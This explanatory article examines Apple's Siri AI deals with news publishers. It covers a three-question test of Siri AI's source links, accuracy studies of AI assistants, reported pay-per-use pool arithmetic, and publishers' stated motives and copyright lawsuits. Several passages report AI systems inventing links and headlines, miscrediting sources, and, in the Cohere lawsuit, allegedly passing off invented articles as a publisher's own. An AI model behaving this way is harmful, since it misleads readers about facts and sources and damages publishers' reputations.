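Scire is deputy editor of Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about the future of journalism. On the day of Apple's announcement, Scire put three questions to Siri AI, about that Monday's top stories, the weekend's events and the latest from the Boston area. Scire judged the answers fairly good but the links to supporting articles much weaker.

| Question | Main stories in the answer | Where the links led |
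|---|---|---|
| Monday's top news | The end of the hurricane season; Amazon's re:Invent conference; failed talks on a unity government in Israel; a White House statement on Nvidia export controls; reports that Kim Jong Un will visit China | A USA TODAY Co. article on Yahoo News; a roundup on the site DailyAI |
| The weekend's news | The seizure of United Fidelity Bank; Iranian threats to American data centers; Spain's political shift to the right | An item on the South African site The Profiler about a United Nations conference; a press release about supply chains |
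| News around Boston | Not reported | The homepages of The Boston Globe and the local CBS and NBC stations |

Of the seven links, only the article on Yahoo News came from a publisher Apple had named, and it opened on Yahoo's site rather than the publisher's. Apple had described that day how links would take readers to a named partner's own platform, but none of the seven did.

The Boston links led to real news organizations but not to particular stories. GeekRadar's *Apple signs news publishers for Siri AI* (2026) points out that a homepage can have a different lead story a few hours later. Even if the story is still there, the reader has to guess which headline matches the sentence in the answer.

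Monday's answer had two links for five stories. One article can support several facts, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but the reader needs to know which link supports which fact. Judging by the web addresses, the Yahoo page was a live feed of Florida news and the DailyAI page was a briefing on AI. The Yahoo page could plausibly have supplied the item about the hurricane season, and the DailyAI page the items about Amazon or Nvidia. Neither is an obvious source for the news from Israel or North Korea.

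The answer about the weekend was the worst of the three. Siri AI gave no links for the stories it ranked highest, and its only two links led to minor, unrelated items on pages dated Monday.

A trial of three questions on one day is too small to measure how often any of this happens. Siri AI might answer the same questions differently an hour later, and Apple may not have connected most of its partners yet. The trial does show that, on the day of the announcement, Siri AI could describe a major story without linking to any source for it. No comparable test appears to have been published by 5 December. A better test would ask Siri AI the same questions every day for several weeks and count how many of its claims the linked pages support.

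### What a link shows about payment and use

A source link does not mean that Apple paid the outlet, because Siri AI can also use open web pages that Apple's crawler, Applebot, has copied. Website owners can opt out, but some may never have thought about doing so. Applebot follows a site's instructions for Google's crawler if the site has none for Applebot.

A link to a partner's article is only slightly better evidence, since Siri AI could have found the same article through the crawler. Apple reportedly pays publishers according to how much it uses their content, but the company has not disclosed whether a link counts as use.

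A detail from a paywalled article in an answer does not establish how Siri AI obtained it. Apple's rule against using such articles depends on the publisher marking them, and the mark works only for whole pages, not sections of one. Other outlets also tend to repeat the main points of an exclusive story, often on free pages, and Siri AI could have picked up the detail from one of those.

A missing link does not show that an outlet's reporting went unused. The three main stories in the answer to Scire's weekend question were too recent to be in the model's training data, so Siri AI must have looked them up, but it linked to no source for them. Partner publishers could have supplied all, some or none of the stories.

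If Siri AI draws on a roundup, it links to the roundup, even if another newsroom did the reporting.

Publishers will find it hard to check this themselves. In June, Search Engine Journal found that Apple offered website owners no report on how often Siri cites their pages. If nobody clicks a link in an answer, the answer may leave no trace in the site's visitor statistics, so the owner may be unable to tell how often Siri uses the site, if at all. Partners may receive usage figures under their contracts, but none appears to have said so.

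### How to check an answer

Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*. Anyone who has to rely on an answer from Siri AI should open the links and go through these steps:

1. Open every link. Some may be broken, and AI assistants sometimes invent web addresses.
2. See whether the link leads to an article. If it leads to a homepage, search the site for the story.
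3. Find the claim in the article. Look for the specific name, number or event in the answer, since an article on the same subject may not support it.
4. Compare the dates. Check when the outlet published the article, whether it has updated it since, and whether that fits the period in the question.
5. Check who did the reporting. Compare the outlet in the byline or credit line, or its owner, with Apple's list of partners.

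The date matters most for stories still developing. GeekRadar gives the example of a news agency that revises a story hours after a newspaper published it. The byline may stay the same while an important number, such as a death toll, changes. If Siri AI gives the earlier figure but links to the later version, the answer will look wrong even though it matched the story as first published.

An answer can be correct even if no partner supplied it, so a reader who only wants to know whether something is true can skip the last step.

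If the answer has no links, the best option is to search for the claim on the sites of outlets likely to have covered it. This can confirm the claim, but not where Siri AI found it. Asking the assistant for its source may produce a useful link, which needs the same checks, but its own description of where it got the information is weak evidence. In a guide to the mistakes AI assistants make with news, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, list inaccurate and unverifiable claims about sources, invented links, and wrong credits for syndicated articles.

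### False headlines in Apple's notification summaries

The best-known false headlines from Apple's notification summaries involved the BBC, now a partner publisher. Apple brought the feature to Britain in December 2024. One summary of BBC News notifications stated that the man charged with murdering the chief executive of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare had shot himself. This was false, and the BBC had not reported it. The same summary covered two other BBC stories correctly.

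The BBC complained to Apple that month. In early January 2025 another summary of its notifications announced that the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship, before he had played the final. Apple first promised an update to make it clearer when Apple Intelligence had written the text. Later in January it switched off the summaries for news and entertainment apps.

The BBC's notifications were accurate, so better sources would not have prevented these mistakes, and Siri AI could misstate a partner's article in the same way. But the false headlines looked like the BBC's own, so readers had little reason to doubt them. A Siri AI answer is more clearly Apple's text, and a link to the right article would let readers catch the error.

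### Studies of news accuracy in AI assistants

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), carried out with the BBC, is one of the largest studies of how assistants handle news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. The study did not include Siri. According to MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says*, 45 percent of answers had at least one significant issue, 31 percent had serious sourcing problems, and 20 percent contained invented details or outdated information. An answer could have more than one of these problems. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

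The EBU was still citing these figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then companies had replaced many of the models behind the assistants, and newer studies are more favorable. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), published in May, compared six models. Gemini 3 Pro ranked third with 93.7 percent accuracy, and GPT-5 ranked fifth with 85 percent.

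The same study tested whether models that link to sources more often are also more accurate. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8 percent of its answers, the second-highest rate, while the more accurate Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest, at 84.7 percent. Across the six models, the rank correlation between citing and accuracy was 0.31, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. With only six models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance, so the number of links in an answer is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

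The models also cited sources less often in Hindi (about 86 percent of answers) than for the United States and Canada (roughly 94 percent), and they were less accurate in Hindi. The study suggests that both problems arose because the search systems found too little relevant material. Siri AI doesn't support Hindi, but it could have a similar problem in languages such as Japanese and Portuguese, since none of the publishers Apple has named works mainly in either.

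*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) tested how well three web browsers with built-in AI summarize an article they already have. On average, the source article fully supported 82.8 percent of the sentences in their summaries. A language model checked the sentences, and people validated its judgements. This result can't be compared directly with the EBU's, because the EBU counted whole answers with at least one significant issue, while this study counted sentences, and an unsupported sentence is not always a significant error. A high rate for sentences can also mean a much lower rate for whole summaries. If each sentence in a five-sentence summary had an independent 82.8 percent chance of being supported, all five would be supported only about 39 percent of the time.

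Results also depend on the product. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The test used questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than both search engines and the AI summaries above search results.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, says that many answers were accurate and that none repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. The chatbots were also inconsistent in how clearly they credited their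 sources.

A licence does not guarantee correct links either. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* tested eight AI search tools in early 2025 by giving them excerpts from news articles and asking for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools were wrong more than 60 percent of the time. ChatGPT correctly identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, even though the paper's owner, Hearst, had an agreement with OpenAI. The tools have improved since, but the result is a reason to test Apple's partnerships by the links Siri AI gives.

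No study appears to have published an error rate for Siri AI on questions about the news. Apple based its models on Gemini, but Gemini's poor score from 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro's higher score from 2026 don't carry over to Siri AI, because it finds its sources through Apple's own service. Most of Gemini's problems in the 2025 study were with sourcing.

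## How publishers are reportedly paid

Telecompaper's *Apple signs up news publishers to support Siri AI responses* notes that Apple disclosed no financial details of the agreements. Apple did not respond when Scire asked for comment on 30 November. Nearly everything known about the payments comes from two news reports based on unnamed sources. One was published in August, when Apple was still negotiating, and the other on the day of the announcement.

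### The reports of August and November

On 12 August The Wall Street Journal reported that Apple had been approaching publishers for some months about multiyear agreements to supply Siri AI with current news. According to the Journal passage Mendes quotes in *Apple seeks publisher deals to give Siri AI better access*, Apple had proposed "a variable compensation plan", under which it would pay publishers when it used their content, and had discussed "a possible nine-figure budget for the payments". Apple declined to comment to the Journal.

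This proposal was unusual because OpenAI and most other large AI companies have typically offered guaranteed fees for broad access to a publisher's work, according to Engadget's *Apple is reportedly turning to publishers for help with Siri AI*. The Next Web's *Apple wants to pay publishers per use, not per year* gives two examples: Amazon agreed to pay The New York Times between $20 million and $25 million a year, and News Corp's agreement with OpenAI was potentially worth more than $250 million over five years. The Next Web calls both sums floors, but News Corp's may not be fully guaranteed, since it is described as only "potentially" worth that much.

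The Journal disclosed that its owner, News Corp, has a commercial agreement to provide news through Apple's services.

The second report, The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool*, came out on 30 November. It cites two people familiar with the deals, who said Apple had set aside a pool of money and would pay publishers from it according to how much it uses their content. The report is better evidence than the August one because it concerns signed agreements, but it still rests on two unnamed people. Many later stories repeat The Information's account, so they don't confirm it independently.

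According to both reports, payment depends on use. The multiyear term and nine-figure budget come from the August talks, and the contracts publishers eventually signed may differ on either.

The Information's report describes money "Apple has set aside", which sounds more like a budget than a share of what Apple earns from Siri AI, though the "revenue pool" in the headline could suggest a share.

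### Where the $100 million figure comes from

The figure of $100 million seems to come from the Journal's "nine-figure budget", which could mean anything from $100 million to just under $1 billion. PhoneArena soon wrote of a "$100+ million deal" and, in the same article, of "hundreds of millions of dollars". The headline *Apple Eyes 9-Figure Deals to Pay Publishers for AI Content* (Katz, 2026) could be taken to mean nine figures for each publisher, but the article explains that this was the budget for all the payments.

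By the time of the announcement, news outlets were crediting the $100 million figure to two different sources. Thesis9 found that India Today credited the Journal with a figure of at least $100 million, and possibly far more. Macworld described a fixed pool with a reported budget of $100 million and credited The Information. India Today's version is easy to explain, since $100 million is the smallest nine-figure sum. Macworld's is harder to trace, because The Information's public summary mentions the pool but not its size. The Information may have learned the figure from its own sources, or Macworld may have combined the two reports. Apple has not confirmed the figure.

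It is also unclear whether the $100 million is a yearly sum. The Journal's sentence about the budget gives no period, and the agreements under discussion were to last several years. Equal shares among the 21 named publishers would be about $4.8 million a year each if the sum is yearly, or about $1.6 million a year each if it covers three years. Equal shares are unlikely, and Apple has more than 21 partners, but even the higher figure is far below what Amazon agreed to pay The New York Times.

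### Leaving the program and refusing training

India Today also reported that publishers can leave the deal if it does not work for them financially, and can stop Apple from training models on their stories while still appearing in Siri AI's answers. Thesis9 could not confirm either term with Apple or the publishers.

The training term is plausible, because Apple already lets any website refuse training without disappearing from its search index. A contract without that choice would give a paid partner less control than an unpaid website has. But PYMNTS's *Apple Discusses Paying Publishers to Improve Siri* notes that some of Apple's earlier agreements with publishers included training rights. The training deals Apple discussed with Condé Nast, NBC News and IAC in 2023 were worth at least $50 million, according to The Next Web. A publisher that sold training rights in an older agreement might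 also have to change that agreement if it no longer wants Apple to train on its work.

A right to leave would make payment by use less risky for a publisher, which could try the program and drop out if it earned too little. The usefulness of that right would depend on the notice period and on what Apple must do with material it already holds. After a publisher left, its free articles could still appear in answers without payment unless it also restricted Apple's crawler.

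### A flat fee, a price per use and a share of a pool

Under a flat fee, Apple would pay an outlet an agreed sum regardless of how often Siri AI used its work. With a fixed price per use, Apple's total bill would rise as people asked more questions about the news. With a fixed pool, Apple would set the total in advance and the publishers would share it.

The August report fits either a price per use or a pool, since both pay publishers when Apple uses their content. The Information's report points to a pool. The simplest formula for dividing one is:

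payment = pool × the outlet's uses ÷ all uses

This is an illustration, not Apple's formula. Suppose the annual pool is $100 million and Siri AI uses partner reporting 1 billion times that year. Each use earns 10 cents, so an outlet with 2 million uses gets $200,000. If total use doubles to 2 billion and the outlet's stays at 2 million, each use earns 5 cents and the outlet gets $100,000.

The table compares the three methods. It uses a flat fee and a price per use that would each also give the outlet $200,000 in the first case.

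| The outlet's uses | All uses | Flat fee | 10 cents per use | Share of a $100 million pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 billion | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 2 million | 2 billion | $200,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| 4 million | 2 billion | $200,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 million | 500 million | $200,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |

KNTS, in *Apple reportedly wants to pay news publishers*, argues that payment by use earns publishers more than a flat fee if Siri AI becomes popular, and less if few people ask it about the news. This is true if Apple pays a fixed price per use, but if it pays out a fixed pool in full, an outlet's payment depends only on its share of all uses. In the third row, Siri AI uses the outlet's work twice as often as in the first, but the outlet earns no more from the pool. In the last row, the outlet's uses halve and its payment stays the same because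 every other outlet's uses halve too.

Competition from other partners is the greater danger for a publisher paid from a fixed pool. Apple has promised to add more partners, and if the pool stays the same size, use of their articles will reduce what the existing partners get.

Apple might not pay out the whole pool. The Next Web treats the nine-figure budget as a ceiling for the program. If Apple paid a fixed price per use up to that ceiling, publishers would earn less in a year of low use, as KNTS expects, and would earn nothing more from further use once total payments reached the ceiling.

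### What a publisher would need to know before signing

A publisher could not estimate its income without knowing what Apple counts as a use. "That definition is where the money lives", as The Next Web puts it. Apple could count a use when:

- the system fetches an article;
- the answer relies on it;
- the answer links to it;
- the user opens the link.

These counting methods can give very different results. If Apple counted only links, no publisher would have earned anything from the three weekend stories that Siri AI described to Scire without a link. Publishers would earn even less if Apple counted only opened links, especially from spoken answers. If Apple counted every fetched article, it would also pay publishers for articles that the system didn't use.

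Each outlet's share of the credit also depends on whether Apple counts articles or outlets. Suppose an answer draws on three short items from one outlet and a long investigation from another. The first outlet would get three quarters of the credit if Apple counts articles, but half if it counts outlets. Similarly, when Siri AI finds a syndicated Associated Press story on a local newspaper's site, Apple could credit the agency, the newspaper, both or neither.

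The publisher would also want to know who counts the uses and whether anyone can check the count, since its own visitor statistics may miss any use that doesn't lead to a click. PYMNTS suggests that payment by use could show publishers how often an AI service relies on their reporting. That would help them only if Apple shares the figures. To check a payment from a pool, an outlet would need the total count as well as its own, because the amount also depends on how often other outlets' work is used. Alternatively, an independent auditor who could see all the counts could check it.

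Payment based only on use has no minimum, but a contract could add one. For example, Apple might guarantee an outlet $50,000 a year and pay more if the outlet's share of the pool exceeded that. It is not publicly known whether any of the Siri AI agreements include such a guarantee.

Finally, the publisher would need to know whether the pool grows. The music service Spotify also divides money according to use, but its pool is a share of its revenue, so it grows when revenue does. Apple could tie its pool to the number of Siri AI users, the number of partners or the income from the expanded access it plans to sell. If it does none of these, the average payment per use will fall as Siri AI becomes more popular.

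### Payment by use or a guaranteed fee

The main argument for payment by use is that it rewards outlets for reporting people ask about. A newspaper that breaks a major story could earn more that month, while Apple would not have to pay for archives nobody needs. Apple might therefore sign more publishers than if it had to guarantee each one a fee. A publisher that expects Siri AI to use it heavily could also earn more than a cautious buyer would offer in advance.

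A guaranteed fee suits the way newsrooms spend money. An investigation into a city council costs the same whether ten people ask about it or ten million, and the newspaper has to pay its reporters long before anyone asks. A fee lets the newspaper plan a budget without relying on Apple's count of how often its work is used. It also gives some protection against changes in Siri AI. If Apple adjusted the assistant to favor news agencies, a newspaper paid by use could lose income even if its journalism was just as good.

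The Next Web notes that European publishers can sign, but that most potential uses will come from elsewhere while Siri AI is unavailable on iPhones in the EU. This would reduce what a French newspaper earns if it is paid by use, but not if it has a guaranteed fee.

Thesis9 suspects that a pool would favor large general-news brands over smaller or specialist titles. The arithmetic supports this, at least for local papers. If one in ten people in a town of 50,000 asked Siri AI a local question every week, and every answer used the town's newspaper once, the paper would get 260,000 uses a year, worth $26,000 at 10 cents each. That would not pay for one full-time reporter in most American towns, even under the generous assumption that the paper has no competition for local questions.

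A guaranteed fee large enough to pay for that reporter would be better for the paper, but Apple may have no reason to offer one. Large publishers have more bargaining power, and negotiating separately with thousands of small ones would be expensive. Many local papers may realistically have to choose between payment by use and no payment. Payment by use is worth having if joining costs little and the paper can leave, but it is a poor basis for hiring anyone. A minimum payment would help these papers most, because a few thousand dollars matters more to them than to a national newspaper.

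A large group such as USA TODAY Co. can add up the uses of all its participating titles, so a year with few uses of articles from one local paper, such as The Tennessean, might matter little to the company. But Apple's agreement is with the company, and there is no public information on whether the money a local paper's articles earn goes back to its newsroom.

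## Why outlets said they joined

Four of the 21 publishers Apple named have publicly explained why they joined, in remarks quoted by the press: the Associated Press, CNN, USA TODAY Co. and the BBC. They talk about accurate answers, people who now get their news from AI, and intellectual property, which here mostly means copyright in their journalism. Only the Associated Press mentions money in the quoted remarks.

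### The four statements

Kristin Heitmann, chief revenue officer of the Associated Press, gave the fullest explanation. Heitmann said that technology companies rely on the agency because accurate answers start with factual, nonpartisan and independent reporting. Heitmann also said that people get information from a growing range of platforms, and called it crucial for technology companies to work with the news industry on commercial models that "protect intellectual property and provide fair compensation".

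An unnamed CNN spokesperson said the agreement fits an AI strategy designed to safeguard CNN's intellectual property, according to Inquisitr's *Apple brings CNN, BBC and AP journalism into Siri AI* (2026). The spokesperson added that CNN has several commercial AI partnerships and is talking to other companies. In these comments, the spokesperson explained why CNN considers the deal acceptable, but not what it hopes to gain.

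Michael Reed, chairman and chief executive of USA TODAY Co., said that Apple "values intellectual property and understands that accurate answers start with trusted journalism". The company also pointed to its local newsrooms, whose work Siri AI can use when someone asks about their hometown. Reed and Heitmann both used the phrase "accurate answers start with", which may be a coincidence or may reflect a theme Apple suggested to its partners.

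For the BBC, Peter Archer wrote that trusted, impartial journalism "has never been more important" as people increasingly turn to AI services to understand the world. Archer ran the BBC's generative AI program when the BBC and the EBU published their study of AI assistants in 2025. He said then that the assistants still had significant problems, but that the BBC wanted them to succeed and was open to working with AI companies.

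Inquisitr produces its stories with AI tools, so the original statements are a better source for the exact words of CNN, USA TODAY Co. or the BBC. The table shows which reasons appear in the remarks quoted so far.

| Publisher | Accuracy | Reach | Intellectual property | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BBC | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| CNN | No | No | Yes | No |
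| USA TODAY Co. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A "no" is weak evidence about motive. Companies write these statements for the public and their new business partner, so they are unlikely to say they joined because they needed the money.

Inquisitr's roundup quotes nobody from the other 17 publishers, and no internal memos. Any of them may have given a reason elsewhere, but until someone finds it, their reasons are unknown:

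- in the United States, The Atlantic, Axios, Condé Nast, Hearst, the Los Angeles Times, Newsmax, People Inc., Sports Illustrated and The Washington Post;
- in Britain, The Guardian and the Telegraph;
- in Canada, The Globe and Mail, Postmedia and the Toronto Star;
- elsewhere, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, RNZ and The Chosun Daily.

### Falling visits from search

Reuters describes two pressures on publishers at the time of the deals. Search engines send them fewer visitors now that they show AI-generated answers, and publishers are doing more in court to stop AI companies from training models on their work without permission.

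Most news sites earn money from visits, either by showing advertisements or by persuading some readers to subscribe. A search engine that answers the question removes much of the reason to visit. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits and on a link inside the summary in 1 percent. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15 percent of visits. Some of this gap may come from differences in what people searched for, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than for others. Google disputed Pew's method and said that the total clicks it sent to websites had stayed fairly stable.

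In November 2025, People Inc.'s chief executive, Neil Vogel, said that Google Search supplied 24 percent of the company's traffic, down from 54 percent two years earlier. Growth in visits from other sources could explain part of this drop in share, but probably not most of it.

Tom's Guide's *Apple’s Siri news fix has a big Gen Z problem* points out that payment matters more to publishers when AI answers make people less likely to click through. Siri AI could also reduce their visits. Suppose an outlet earns 5 cents in advertising from each visit, and one in five Siri AI answers based on its work replaces a visit. The outlet then loses an average of 1 cent per answer, so a payment of more than 1 cent per answer leaves it better off, not counting lost subscriptions.

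An outlet that refuses to sign may still lose those visits, without being paid, because Siri AI can answer the same question from another publisher's article or from the open web. This makes it hard to tell whether an outlet that signed likes Apple's terms or merely prefers them to no deal.

### Licences with other AI companies

Many of the partners had already licensed their work to other AI companies. Thesis9, relying on TechCrunch, lists OpenAI agreements with the Associated Press, The Atlantic and Axios; Google agreements with CNN and The Guardian; and Meta agreements with CNN and USA Today. Anthropic reportedly signed its first such deal with the Associated Press in November, weeks before Apple's announcement.

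The table also lists other well-known agreements and copyright lawsuits. It is incomplete because companies don't announce every contract, and a dash doesn't mean there is no licence or lawsuit.

| Partner | Has licensed work to | Has sued |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | – |
| The Atlantic | OpenAI | Cohere |
| Axios | OpenAI | – |
| CNN | Google, Meta | – |
| Condé Nast | OpenAI, Amazon | Cohere |
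| Hearst | OpenAI, Amazon | – |
| Los Angeles Times | Perplexity | Cohere |
| People Inc. | OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta | – |
| The Washington Post | OpenAI | – |
| USA TODAY Co. | Meta, Microsoft, Perplexity | – |
| The Guardian | OpenAI, Google | Cohere |
| The Globe and Mail | – | OpenAI |
| Postmedia | – | OpenAI |
| Toronto Star | – | OpenAI, Cohere |

CNN's record fits its statement if safeguarding intellectual property means deciding who may use it and on what terms, but not if it means keeping CNN's journalism away from AI companies altogether.

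USA TODAY Co. has both sold access to its content and blocked AI bots. Its agreement with Meta, announced in December 2025, covers new and archival content from USA TODAY, the company's local publications and its sports wires. In the company's announcement, Reed called the deal a testament to the value of that content. Two months earlier, he had told investors that the company blocked 75 million AI bots in September 2025 alone, about 70 million of them from OpenAI. That is good evidence that the company acts on its stated interest in intellectual property. It also suggests that payment matters a great deal to the company, even though Reed's quoted remark about Apple does not use the word.

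People Inc. already had a deal that paid it by use before it signed with Apple. Vogel described its 2025 agreement with Microsoft as "a la carte", meaning that Microsoft pays for what it uses, and contrasted it with the company's "all-you-can-eat" deal with OpenAI. The Microsoft agreement shows that People Inc. was willing to accept terms similar to the payment pool Apple reportedly uses, but the company has not been quoted on why it accepted Apple's terms.

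### The Canadian case against OpenAI

All three Canadian partners are suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The Globe and Mail, Postmedia and the Toronto Star's parent, Torstar, brought the case in Ontario in November 2024 with The Canadian Press and CBC/Radio-Canada, which Apple did not name as partners. They allege that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models without permission or payment, got around technical barriers on their websites and broke the sites' terms of use. They want damages of up to C$20,000 per article, a share of OpenAI's profits and an order barring further use of their articles.

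OpenAI replied that it trains its models on publicly available data, in keeping with fair use and related international copyright principles. It also argued that an Ontario court had no authority over the case because it is an American company and did the work elsewhere. Justice Jessica Kimmel rejected that argument in November 2025 and let the case go ahead in Ontario. She did not rule on whether OpenAI had infringed the publishers' copyright.

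When the Canadian companies sued another AI company, they said that they welcomed new technology as long as its makers followed the law and used intellectual property on fair terms. An agreement with Apple is consistent with that position. None of the three has been quoted on whether Apple's terms are fair.

### The case against Cohere

Five partners are among the 14 publishers that sued Cohere, a Toronto company that sells AI models to businesses, in federal court in New York in February 2025. The five are The Atlantic, Condé Nast, The Guardian, the Los Angeles Times and the Toronto Star.

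This lawsuit is closer to what Apple is paying for, because it concerns retrieving articles to answer questions as well as training. The publishers allege that Cohere's system fetched their articles when users asked questions, then reproduced them or summarized them so fully that nobody would need the original. They also accuse Cohere of passing off invented articles as theirs. The complaint says that, when asked for a Guardian article about the 2023 attack on the Nova music festival in Israel, the system produced a text that confused the attack with a mass shooting in Nova Scotia.

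Cohere called the lawsuit misguided and frivolous. It asked the court to dismiss part of it, including the claims about summaries and invented articles, but Judge Colleen McMahon refused in November 2025. Like the ruling in the Canadian case, hers let the publishers continue without deciding who was right. Both rulings are now a year old, so the court records may show later decisions.

The five publishers have argued in court that an AI company needs permission to look up and summarize their articles. Their agreements with Apple allow it to do something similar in return for payment. This suggests that control of intellectual property was one motive, although none of them has been quoted giving it as a reason for the Apple deal.

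Licences may also help publishers in court. American judges deciding whether a use is fair consider its effect on the market for the original, and a publisher can point to paying customers as proof that such a market exists. But in two cases about books in June 2025, federal judges in California refused to count lost fees for AI training as the relevant kind of harm. Publishers might have a stronger argument about lost fees for looking up articles, since a summary of today's news can compete directly with the article.

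Thesis9 observes that paying publishers lowers Apple's risk of a lawsuit. Publishers can still license their work to one AI company while suing others, as The New York Times is doing with a paid agreement with Amazon and litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft.

### Public broadcasters

The BBC, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation and RNZ need Apple's money less than newspapers do. British households pay for most of the BBC's domestic services through a licence fee, and the Australian and New Zealand governments fund the other two. In return, these broadcasters are supposed to serve the whole public. If some people ask an assistant for the news, a broadcaster has good reason to want its reporting in the answers, even if nobody visits its website.

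Archer's statement fits this role well. But Siri AI can't reach everyone, because it needs a fairly recent Apple device and excludes children under 13. It also can't guarantee the impartiality Archer mentions. Even if the BBC edits an article for balance, Siri AI may combine it with others and leave parts out.

The BBC also cares about control and payment, although Archer mentioned neither in the quoted remark. In June 2025 the BBC threatened to sue the AI search company Perplexity unless it stopped copying BBC content, deleted what it had and proposed compensation. Perplexity called the claims manipulative and opportunistic.

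Apple plans to charge for greater use of Siri AI, so giving it a public broadcaster's journalism for free would make licence-fee payers subsidize its product. A fee would return some of that value to the broadcaster, though one could argue that Apple should have the journalism for free because the public has already paid for it. Taking a fee creates a small conflict of interest for newsrooms that report on Apple, including commercial ones.

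The Australian Broadcasting Corporation and RNZ might care about reach because they have a duty to the public, but that duty is not evidence of why they signed.

### Commercial publishers and the Associated Press

Commercial publishers need reach to bring in revenue. A Siri AI user who learns something from the Telegraph and never opens the link has seen no advertisement and bought no subscription. Reach helps the paper only if some of those users visit later or if Apple pays enough to make up for those who don't.

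When Condé Nast signed with OpenAI in August 2024, its chief executive, Roger Lynch, told staff that technology companies had eroded publishers' ability to earn money from their work, most recently through search, and that the deal would begin to make up for some of the lost revenue. He also mentioned reaching audiences wherever they are, with proper credit and compensation. Condé Nast may have had other reasons for signing with Apple.

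USA TODAY Co. stresses its local coverage, which is also where it has most to offer Apple, because few other companies can supply reporting from so many American towns. The company promises that users can ask about their hometown, but this depends on Siri AI finding the right article, and Scire's question about Boston gives some reason to doubt that it will.

The Associated Press belongs in neither group. It is a not-for-profit organization, but it earns money by selling news to others, so losing visits to its own website matters less to it than to a newspaper. Its traditional customers have also become less dependable. In 2024, two large newspaper chains, McClatchy and Gannett (now USA TODAY Co.), said they would stop using its journalism. Heitmann's statement describes technology companies as a growing group of customers alongside media outlets. The agreement with Apple looks like an extension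 of the agency's ordinary business.

### Objections and replies

Staff at partner publishers have complained about secrecy in earlier deals. When The Atlantic signed with OpenAI in May 2024, its union said members were deeply troubled by the opaque agreement and asked management to explain what it had licensed and how OpenAI would use it. The magazine's chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, had defended the deal by saying that AI search would become one of the main ways people navigate the web. This argument about reach doesn't answer the union's question. Staff could ask the same about the Apple deals, since neither the contracts nor the method of payment is public.

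Days before that deal, Jessica Lessin, the founder of The Information, argued in The Atlantic itself that media companies were making a huge mistake with AI. In her view, publishers had spent years adapting to technology companies' plans, had suffered when those plans changed, and were about to repeat the experience. Facebook, for example, began paying American publishers for a news section in 2019, told them in 2022 that it would not renew the payments, and closed the section in the United States in 2024. In Canada, its parent company, Meta, has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram since August 2023 rather than pay publishers under a new law.

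The partners' best reply is that they don't depend on Apple alone. CNN says it has several AI partnerships, and Reed describes the Siri AI deal as part of a long relationship with Apple that already includes the App Store, Apple Podcasts, Apple News and Apple News+. That relationship is somewhat reassuring, but the deal also makes USA TODAY Co. rely on Apple in more ways than before. The reported right to leave the program would be a better safeguard.

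The New York Times raised a different objection when it left Apple News in 2020. It wanted platforms to send readers to its own site and apps, where it controls the presentation, the relationship with the reader and the business rules, and said that Apple News did not allow this. The Times has since supplied Apple News+ with work from The Athletic and its product-review site Wirecutter, so it does not object to all dealings with Apple. Siri AI's links are meant to lead to a publisher's own site or app, which addresses part of the complaint, but the publisher has no evident control over how Siri AI's answers present its reporting. The Times has not said whether this is related to its absence from Apple's list.

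Dimitrios Amprazis, writing for the Greek site Techmaniacs, thinks that deals with selected outlets raise serious questions about the range of voices people encounter in the news. If Siri AI favors its paid partners, outlets without a contract could become harder to find, and Apple would have a large say in which ones those are. None of the four partners addresses this in their quoted remarks. Apple has promised to add global and regional publishers, and the publishers on its list range politically from The Guardian to Newsmax. But Apple named no Greek publisher, and a varied selection of American outlets does little to broaden Greek news. So far, there is no evidence that Siri AI favors its partners.

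Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers* asks how much negotiating power publishers have and whether AI licensing can become a meaningful source of visits and revenue. Heitmann called for "fair compensation," but the Associated Press has not said publicly whether Apple's payments meet that standard.

An assistant can also damage a publisher's reputation by getting its reporting wrong. The BBC has faced this problem before, and complained about Apple's notification summaries. Tom's Guide argues that Apple needs sources with editors, corrections and someone who takes the blame for mistakes. Partner publishers can provide all of these for their own articles, but they can't correct a sentence that Siri AI has written, and no one quoted explains who will take the blame for its mistakes.
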